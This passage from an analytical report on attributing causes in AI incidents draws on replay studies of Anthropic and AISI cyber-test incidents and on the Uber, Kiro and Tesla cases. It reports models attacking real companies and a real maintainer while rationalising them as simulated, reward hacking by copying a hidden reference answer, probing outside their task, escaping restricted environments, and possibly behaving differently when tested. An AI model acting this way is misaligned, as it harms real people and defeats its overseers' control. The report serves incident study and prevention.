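| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
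| Opus 4.7 | Added a forceful note that access was prohibited | 0% |

The signs of a real internet had a large effect on what Mythos 5 wrote but no clear effect on what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, they raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. If a belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its actions, as Anthropic supposed in July, weakening that belief should have made the actions less common. Only certainty that the internet was real made a difference, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

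Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote during the incident that the company was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real therefore changed little, but telling the model that the company was not part of the exercise stopped most of the attacks. Giving the cause as "the model did it" would have hidden this difference, which affects the remedy. A clear list of permitted targets might have been enough for Opus 4.7.

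Anthropic tested a reminder of the permitted targets on Mythos 5 as well. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent actions lead it to continue on the same course.

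The result casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But it doesn't refute the suggestion, because a limit stated at the start might have kept the model from forming the plan at all. To test that, Anthropic would have to rerun the exercise from the beginning with a clearer prompt.

Replays have weaknesses too. The model starts with everything that happened before the replay begins, so it may simply continue harmful work already under way. Another model has to imitate the outside systems' responses, and may do so unconvincingly. Anthropic also relied on models to classify most of the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient should distort both sides of a comparison in roughly the same way.

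### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. The company warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

Anthropic later replayed the transcript from the point where the research model recognised the real company, allowing up to ten further actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never stopped, so the evidence that the company was real did sometimes make it stop.

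Despite the low figure, the model might have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions and a 90% chance within four hundred. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has just explained away one sign that a company is real may be more likely to explain away the next. Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth.

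The July reading was a case of outcome bias. Anthropic had judged the model's conduct partly by how one run ended, and most of the replays ended differently. The same caution applies when a run ends badly. An investigator can't tell from one harmful transcript whether the model acts this way half the time or once in ten thousand runs, and those rates call for different responses.

Other replays traced a cause to the design of the test. The research model had lost access to its intended target partway through its run. Anthropic changed the model's instructions so that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. When replayed with the new instructions from the point where it discovered the loss, the model gave up within four turns every time. When replayed from the later point where it debated whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in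 40% of replays. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried to stop seven more times. Both models tended to press on, but in these two runs the deployer had left them with no working way to stop.

### The UK replays

AISI deliberately switched on internet access for its July test, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic noted in October. The model behaved similarly in tests set up by different organisations, so a connection left open by mistake can't be the whole explanation.

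Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the most serious run. When a run becomes too long for a model to take in at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer, who was in charge of the software project, was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the internet.

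With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three cases concerning, but the other 22 are at least as informative for tracing causes. A plain prohibition changed the outcome far more than 16 pieces of evidence about who would be harmed. Anthropic's results are similar, since Mythos 5 responded to reminders of its limits and to flat statements of fact, but hardly at all to evidence it had to weigh for itself.

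The original summary used words such as "persona" for real people, which might have carried the error from one part of the run to the next. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones in all their experiments, and Mythos 5 still continued the attack. The misleading words may nonetheless have contributed to the original attack.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The wording of the question affected this result too. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

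The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. The researchers take this as a sign of "motivated reasoning", which is much the same as what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

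Hindsight may have affected the list, because its compilers knew that the maintainer was real. Flaws are easier to see in arguments for a conclusion we know to be false. As a check, reviewers who did not know whether the maintainer was real could regrade the arguments. The comparison between models is less open to this objection, since the researchers applied the same list to all of them.

### How much the model mattered

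Investigators can separate the model's effect from that of the circumstances by putting several models in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In a similar AISI test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

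Both tests found the behaviour much more often in Mythos 5 than in the other models, which is good evidence that something about this model made it more likely. Their results for the newer Claude models differ greatly. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither test was designed to estimate the rate in ordinary use, which could be lower than either figure.

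The newer models may also have noticed that someone was testing them. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. A model can also score low because it lacks the ability to do harm. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for not completing an attack.

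The simulations complicate Anthropic's results as well. The models took severely harmful actions only when they described the situation as fake in some respect, which it was. A model that correctly recognises a simulation and attacks nobody real has arguably done nothing wrong. AISI still recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence. That seems right for Mythos 5, because it had twice described real targets as simulated and attacked them.

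### Looking for a cause in training

If a tendency belongs to the model, the next place to look is training. Much of the relevant training for these models was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The developer builds each task, its surroundings and its scoring rule, which together make up a training environment. If the scoring rule has a loophole, the model can earn rewards by using it.

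OpenAI reviewed its models' training after the Hugging Face incident and found many rewards of this kind. In one case an agent obtained a hidden reference answer, submitted it as its own work and earned a reward. During part of one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the model probed systems outside its task more often. In such a run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious messages, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

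The increase in probing could have come from rewards teaching the model to probe, from the model becoming more capable and finding more openings, or from later tasks containing more faults. The trend alone can't distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's examples of rewarded probing make the first more credible because they show that such rewards existed, but they don't show how much of the increase the rewards caused.

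OpenAI also looked at the tasks the agents were attempting. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

That is a very strong correlation, and OpenAI concludes that the difficult tasks were a significant factor, though it is less clear why. An impossible task leaves a model with no legitimate way to succeed, which may push it towards illegitimate ones. But hard tasks also take longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board, whatever the reason. OpenAI could separate these explanations by rerunning the tests with the impossible tasks repaired, or with every agent given the same amount of time. If agents gave up on impossible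 tasks early and seldom used the board, time would look like the more important factor.

Anthropic searched its training for the cause of biased reasoning but found no single cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that an action was within the letter of the rules, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. The rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that its environments directly rewarded the habit. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that training may favour models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic's earlier figures are some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, but the classifier that flagged these episodes may have missed subtler cases, and models can also pick up a habit from training on something else.

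Anthropic found a closer match in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In these, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. This often happened in faulty tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. Because many training environments are simulations, a model could learn that "this is a simulation" is usually right, and keep concluding it when its surroundings are real.

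This would be a different fault from motivated reasoning, because the model would be applying a good rule in an unusual situation. But it doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less often as its run continued. If anything, a fixed assumption should have weakened as evidence against it built up. The momentum effect may explain the decline, so several tendencies could have acted together.

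### Adding and removing training data

A developer can test a suspected cause in training by changing the training. Suppose the refund model's developer suspects that training on conversations with truthful customers contributed to the refunds. It could take a saved copy of the model from midway through training, finish training it once with those conversations and once without them, and run the refund conversation a hundred times on each version. If the model gave 40 refunds when trained with the conversations and 10 when trained without them, the conversations would be a contributing factor.

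The developer should train several copies of each version, because two training runs can turn out differently by chance. It also should not rule out a set of conversations as a cause just because removing it changes nothing. If two sets each taught the model to trust claims of approval, removing only one might have no effect, as with the customer's sentence and the screenshot.

Anthropic has done something close to this. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the copy with the extra training about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.

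The comparison is better evidence than a trend within one training run, because Anthropic deliberately changed the training and both models started from the same copy. It shows that more training of this kind would probably have reduced biased reasoning, but not what introduced the tendency. Similarly, a cap can prevent a refund without explaining why the model believed the customer. The scores also come from 12 simulated scenarios, not the incident. Anthropic could narrow that gap by running the extra-trained copy through the decision points in the original transcript.

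Anthropic has also tested the suspected cause by adding it to a model's training. It trained the model on 80 real environments that it knew models could exploit, or had exploited, to earn undeserved rewards. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. Training of this kind can therefore produce the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that it caused the real incidents, because Anthropic had concentrated the faulty environments far more heavily than a developer would by accident.

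Repeating a real training run without the suspected data would be a more direct test, but for a large model it would be very expensive, and the developer would have to decide in advance which data to suspect. Starting from a saved copy of the model costs less, as Anthropic's comparison shows, but can't remove anything the model learned before that copy was made.

### Whether a model's disposition is a cause

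A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as Mythos 5's tendency to continue a task despite signs of harm. Some people would call a disposition a cause in its own right. Others would say it is only a visible result of the developer's choices, and that naming it as a cause protects the people who made those choices.

The comparisons between models support the first view. When investigators changed only the model and kept the situation the same, the rate of harmful action changed greatly, so the disposition passes the counterfactual test. The disposition also helps predict behaviour in other settings. In simulated programming and data work unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. A deployer can act on this difference without knowing anything about how the models were trained.

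No one at Anthropic chose the disposition the way someone chooses a setting. The company had full access to the training data and looked for the disposition's origin, but could not find it. An investigator who insisted on naming a human decision as the cause might have to make one up.

The history of Mythos 5 supports the second view. Anthropic trained two versions. One included early environments for teaching appropriate limits, and the other left them out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The version without the environments did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation between earlier runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the environments was a mistake and that their removal probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

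Judging that choice only by what followed would be unfair, because Anthropic had some weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. But Anthropic did give up some training in good conduct for a more convenient product, and an investigation that stopped at "Mythos 5 is reckless" would not have uncovered that decision.

The two views conflict only if an incident can have just one cause. A disposition can be a cause alongside the choices behind it, just as a worn brake is a cause of a crash even when someone decided not to replace it. The disposition is a poor place to stop when the investigator can go further, or when nobody has tested whether it exists. One harmful transcript is not enough to show that it does. The behaviour should recur in replays, occur more often in this model than in others, and persist when the investigator changes the details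 of the situation.

Mythos 5 meets these conditions fairly well. The research model's case is weaker, because it often abandoned the task when Anthropic gave it a proper way to stop. For Mythos 5, the branch leads to the choice between the two versions. An investigator could ask who made that choice, which test results they saw, and whether anyone was responsible for objecting.

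## Assigning causes to developer, deployer and user

By this stage the investigator may have traced one branch of causes back to a decision by the developer. The deployer and the user have their own branches, and the findings have to set out what each party contributed. Customers, insurers and courts will read them closely, so the parties have good reason to argue over the wording.

### Three questions about each party

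The investigator can ask what each party controlled, what they knew at the time, and what they were obliged to do. In the refund case, the customer controlled the wording of the message, knew at least what the manager had said, and was obliged to be truthful. The shop controlled the refund tool. Its engineers may not have known that a customer could talk the agent into a refund, and no rule required them to cap refunds. The developer controlled the training and the manual, and could have tested how the model handled false claims. No regulation covered the matter, so the developer's obligations depended mainly on its contract with the shop.

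A company with two roles needs an entry for each, and some incidents need entries for other parties. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) distinguish companies that build agents from those that provide the underlying models. The kitchen shop built its own agent, but many shops would buy one, and the seller would then need an entry too.

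Investigators next apply the counterfactual test to the things each party controlled, one at a time, testing a specific change such as a £100 cap on refunds. The results are the parties' contributions. Investigators then use the answers about knowledge and obligation only if somebody has asked for a judgement of fault. Keeping these steps separate helps to distinguish blame from causation.

The two steps aren't completely separate, because obligations affect which omissions investigators think to test. The bank that transferred the £600 could also have blocked the payment. Its failure to do so passes the counterfactual test, as the missing cap does, but few investigators would list it because nobody expects a bank to check whether a refund is due. Investigators can at least write such expectations down, so that a reader who thinks banks should check refunds knows what to dispute.

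### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

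The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only soften a collision, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

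The table applies the three questions to this crash.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have known | What it was supposed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator (user) | The steering and brakes, whenever she took over | How the system worked, since the NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge | Watch the road and the system, and intervene in an emergency |
| Uber (developer and deployer) | The software, the number of operators in the car, and the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had deactivated | The system was unfinished and would sometimes fail; Uber also had recordings of its operators but rarely checked them | Manage the risks of its tests, without federal safety standards for such systems |
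| Arizona | The conditions for testing on its roads | Little about each system's safety, because it had no application process that examined safety | Oversee the tests |
| The pedestrian | Where and when she crossed | Signs prohibited crossing there, although a decorative brick path looked like a walkway | Cross elsewhere, under Arizona law |

The pedestrian was not a developer, deployer or user, so an investigator who considered only those three roles would have left her out. The same investigator would also have left out the city of Tempe, which the NTSB did not name in its statement of causes. But the city replaced the brick path after the crash with rocks that were hard to walk on, which shows that an organisation can have something worth fixing even if nobody has listed it as a cause.

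The counterfactual test is clearest for the operator. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Its findings about some of Uber's decisions are more general, namely that Uber removed safeguards and increased the risk of testing on public roads when it deactivated the Volvo's braking and warning systems and took a second operator out of the car. Arizona's contribution is the hardest to test because nobody knows what Uber would have changed to get a permit.

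The NTSB then named the "probable cause" as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight last, as further factors.

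In its detailed findings, the NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concluded that Uber's safety culture had helped to produce it. If so, another operator might well have looked away too, and replacing this one would have done little for safety. The order of the list obscures this by making Uber's failings look like smaller causes unrelated to her distraction, and anyone who reads only the first item will conclude that a woman died because the operator was looking at her phone.

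The order doesn't match the NTSB's recommendations, either. Two went to the federal highway safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators, one to Uber and none to the operator.

There is a reasonable case for naming her first, because her inattention was close to the crash in the chain of causes and there was strong evidence that it made a difference. The order may run from nearer causes to more distant ones. If so, a sentence explaining that would have discouraged people from treating it as a ranking. The Australian investigators' tests avoid this problem because each factor either counts as contributing or doesn't, and none has to be named the probable cause.

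It is hard to tell how much the order of causes in the NTSB's statement influences readers. METRO Magazine emphasised Uber's safety culture. Bus & Motorcoach News reported that the pedestrian, the owner, the operator and the regulators were all "probable causes", under a headline about "plenty of blame", although the NTSB states that it does not assign blame. Neither magazine followed the NTSB's order, but two trade magazines are weak evidence. A better test would give one group of readers the original statement and another a version that lists Uber first, then ask both groups what should change.

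### Amazon and "user error"

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a disruption in one of its 39 regions. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

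Amazon responded in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December disruption disagree mainly about which factor to call the cause. Amazon's statement did not deny that Kiro had made the changes, and the newspaper had already reported the company's view that this was user error.

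"User error" is a strange name for this incident if we separate the roles. Amazon blamed a misconfigured set of permissions, and setting permissions is the deployer's work even if the same engineer was also the user. One of Amazon's remedies, mandatory peer review for access to the production systems that customers rely on, was also a change by the deployer. The term "user error" may lead readers to picture one careless engineer, when Amazon had built the tool, deployed it and employed the people using it.

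Amazon also argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. This is a good reason to count the excessive permissions as a contributing factor, since narrower ones might have prevented the disruption. But Kiro may still have made a difference, because an engineer with the same permissions might have been much less likely to delete the environment.

Amazon could investigate this by giving the original problem and permissions to Kiro a hundred times and to a hundred engineers, using isolated copies of the system. If Kiro deleted the environment in 30 runs and only one engineer did so, the choice of tool would also be a contributing factor. If the rates were about the same, Amazon would have good evidence for "not AI". Its statement includes no such comparison.

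An account of an incident can also overstate the AI's role. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized" and its autonomous actions as central to the events. But the newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes. If they were right, calling the changes "unauthorized" obscures a decision by the people in charge of the tool. The OECD warns that these entries do not represent its official views.

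Neither "user error" nor "AI error" explains why Kiro had so much freedom. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" and that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. This may have encouraged engineers to rely on Kiro, but an investigator would have to ask the people involved in December whether it influenced them.

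Amazon published another rebuttal in March, after reports about outages on its shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that the reference to AI was deleted before a staff meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

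That explanation is difficult to reconcile with "unrelated to AI". If the tool had given accurate advice, the engineer would presumably have acted differently, so the advice looks like a contributing factor, as do the outdated wiki and the engineer's trust in the advice. Amazon instead emphasised that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. That may well be the best thing to fix, but it doesn't make the other three factors irrelevant.

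Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to leave "AI" out of its explanation. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, which makes their account harder to check. Neither fact shows who was right. A list of contributing factors would have left less to argue about, because both sides could have accepted most of it.

### A misunderstanding between two organisations

All the parties to the Kiro disruption worked for one company. But in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular left the internet connection open. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July happened in April, but neither company noticed the open connection until late July. Anthropic did not explain in that account who had assumed what.

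The three questions help narrow this down. Anthropic controlled the prompt, which set no limits on where the model could look for its target. Irregular chose the fictional target company, whose name in one test matched a real business's web address. Anthropic and Irregular could both have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and neither knew that the connection was open. The published accounts don't establish which of them was obliged to check it. If each thought the other was responsible, that misunderstanding was also a contributing factor.

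Suppose that a check by either Anthropic or Irregular before the tests began would have revealed the open connection. Each company's missing check then passes the counterfactual test, because either check alone would have prevented the incidents and all of the harm. For the same reason, it would be wrong to conclude that each company contributed half.

Investigators could list the misunderstanding as a separate factor and attribute it to both companies: "Each company relied on the environment being isolated, and neither confirmed that it was." A remedy then has to change how the companies work together. If the finding named only Irregular, Irregular might improve its environment, but Anthropic might have the same misunderstanding with its next partner.

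In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asked them to write prompts with instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This change is useful because the instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

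Anthropic also wrote in August that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" to the July incidents. This is correct if it refers only to the company's own systems, which the models didn't need to break out of. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that its security work had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, it had said that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Whether its security contributed therefore depends on whether "internal" includes monitoring tests that a partner hosts. Investigators should describe the missing monitoring so that their finding doesn't depend on the meaning of that word.

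### Why contributions don't add up to 100%

Replay experiments seem to show how much each party contributed, which many readers will want to know. In a new set of invented figures for the refund agent, "harm" means that the agent overpays a customer by more than £100.

| What the investigator changes | Runs that end in harm | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | |
| Removes the customer's message about the manager | 8% | 12 points |
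| Uses the developer's earlier model | 5% | 15 points |
| Caps the refund tool at £100 | 0% | 20 points |

The drops total 47 points, although there are only 20 to explain, because many of the harmful runs needed several factors together and each drop counts every run that the change would have prevented. If the investigator could match the runs one by one, and no change caused new harm, then of every 20 harmful runs, 12 would have depended on the customer's message, 15 on the newer model, and all 20 on the missing cap. At least 7 would therefore have depended on all three.

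Dividing each drop by the total of 47 points doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting shares depend on which changes the investigator tests. The customer's message would get 25.5%, the newer model 31.9% and the missing cap 42.6%. If the investigator also tests a rule that an employee must confirm large refunds, and that rule also reduces harm to 0%, the drops total 67 points. The share for the customer's message then falls to about 18%, although the customer has done nothing differently.

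In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose giving each event a degree of responsibility for an outcome. If the event is a cause of the outcome, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If the event is not a cause, the degree is 0.

They illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The degrees total 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) puts it, the degree of responsibility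 "does not act like probability at all".

The definition does fix a weakness in the counterfactual test. Either the customer's screenshot or the sentence about the manager would have triggered the payment without the other, so the test counted neither as a cause. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, k is 1 for each, because the payment depends on one once the investigator removes the other. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the missing cap has a degree of 1.

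The degree of responsibility is less helpful in the original version, without the screenshot. If changing the sentence, the model or the cap alone would have prevented the payment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the shop still doesn't know which to fix first. Chockler and Halpern also assume that the investigator knows all the relevant facts and how the causes work together, which is rarely true for an AI model that behaves differently from run to run.

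"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" defines a party's degree of blame as, roughly, the degree of responsibility it should have expected before acting, given what it knew. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

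Suppose the shop's engineer thought there was a one-in-ten chance that some customer would talk the agent into a large refund that only a cap could prevent. The engineer's degree of blame for leaving out the cap is then 1/10. Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. If a competent engineer would have put the chance at one in two, the degree of blame rises to 1/2, while the missing cap's contribution to the loss stays the same. The degree of blame still doesn't settle moral fault, because their definitions leave out intentions and available alternatives.

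### What a Shapley division assumes

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group has produced, gives shares that add up to the total increase in the rate of harm. The investigator imagines a situation with none of the factors, then adds them one at a time and notes how much each one raises the rate. The investigator repeats this for every possible order, and each factor's share is its average increase.

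The calculation for the refund agent needs one more invented figure. Suppose harm occurs in 2% of runs that use the earlier model with no cap and no message about a manager. Harm never occurs when there is a cap.

| Order in which the factors are added | Points added by the message | Points added by the newer model | Points added by the missing cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, model, missing cap | 0 | 0 | 20 |
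| Message, missing cap, model | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Model, message, missing cap | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Model, missing cap, message | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Missing cap, message, model | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Missing cap, model, message | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6 | 9.5 |

The averages total exactly 20. The missing cap gets 47.5% of the harm, the newer model 30% and the customer's message 22.5%. The investigator has made several assumptions to get these precise-looking figures.

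The calculation gives equal weight to every order in which the factors could be introduced, although the shop had set up the refund tool long before the customer wrote. The result also depends on what the investigator compares each factor with. The developer's earlier model made the mistake in 5% of runs, but a rival's model might never make it, and comparing the newer model with that one would give the newer model a larger share.

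The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the factors. If the investigator lists the missing employee confirmation separately from the missing cap, and either safeguard would have prevented all the harm, the shop's two omissions together get 62.5%, while the newer model's share falls to 21.25% and the message's to 16.25%. The facts are the same as in the first calculation, when the shop also had no confirmation step. The developer and the shop could therefore each reduce their own share by listing the other's omissions separately.

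Reporting the four rates from the replays is more useful. From them, the shop can see that a cap would prevent every large loss, and the developer can see that its newer model causes harm four times as often as the earlier one. Anyone who then has to divide the cost can choose a method and defend it.

### Why a Florida jury had to use percentages

A court may have to divide the cost of an incident among the parties responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was bending down to look for a dropped phone when he drove a Tesla equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's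 *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

Florida law requires a court to enter judgment against each liable party "on the basis of such party's percentage of fault" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Navigating Florida’s Comparative Fault Statute*, 2016). Hoodline (2026) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News, but his 67% share of the fault still reduced what Tesla had to pay.

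The jury's percentages had to total 100 because it was dividing a single sum of money. The 33% doesn't measure how much the car contributed to the crash. If either an attentive driver or a better-designed car would have prevented the crash, then the driver's inattention and the car's design were both necessary causes, like the two missing checks at Anthropic and Irregular.

"Fault" here does not necessarily mean negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, points out that the case was tried only on strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been negligent. Most of the award was also not based on the fault percentages, since the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

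People still cite the percentages as evidence of who was mainly to blame. The Washington Legal Foundation uses the 67% to argue that somebody else was primarily responsible and that Tesla should pay no punitive damages. The Marquette post calls the same verdict "a major vindication" of the plaintiffs' case against Tesla.

The verdict may not be final. The trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

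An investigator who wants to prevent the next incident doesn't have to divide damages among the parties. Federal law also protects the NTSB by barring the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages arising from an accident. That law would not cover a shop's report on its own AI agent, and an insurer might well ask to see one. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. The shop therefore has a reason to word its findings carefully, but it doesn't need to give each party's share of responsibility as a percentage. An insurer can calculate those shares from the replay rates, which couldn't be recovered if the report gave only the shares.

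### A statement of causes for the refund

The shop can now write a statement of who did what, how the investigator tested each factor, and where the search stopped. It doesn't need to include a probable cause or a phrase like "user error".

> The shop's AI agent refunded £600 for a coffee machine bought four months earlier, although the shop's limit was thirty days. The customer had written that a manager agreed to the refund, but no manager had. We found four contributing factors, given here in order of time, not importance. First, the developer released a model that often treats a claim of approval as the approval. In replays, it caused a loss of more than £100 in 20% of runs, compared with 5% for the developer's earlier model. The developer says it trained the newer model mostly on conversations with truthful customers, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference. Second,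 the developer and the shop did not make sure that advice about payment caps reached the shop's engineers, who read the manual's chapter for shops when the advice was in the chapter for banks. Third, the shop let the agent pay refunds without a cap or an employee's confirmation. With a £100 cap, no replay produced a loss of more than £100. Fourth, the customer made an incorrect claim about the manager. Without it, 8% of replays produced a loss of more than £100. These factors overlap, so their effects cannot be added up or treated as shares of the loss. A week earlier, an employee saw a £12 refund outside the limit and did not report it, but we could not establish whether a report would have led anyone to set a cap in time. We make no finding of fault, and we do not know whether the customer lied or misunderstood a telephone call. We traced the shop's part in the incident back to the engineers'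 work before Christmas, where the shop can change its procedures. We traced the developer's part only to the model's behaviour, because we could not examine the training data or retrain the model.

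## When limits on access end the search

The shop's investigator had good reason to look for causes in how the developer trained the model, but had no access to that training. Investigators can also run out of time, be limited to questions someone else chose, agree to leave out company secrets, or find that records no longer exist. Limits like these can end a search just before it reaches the most important cause.

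Nearly all of these limits affected the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face break-in. METR published the terms in unusual detail, so outsiders can see where each limit took effect.

### Six days at OpenAI

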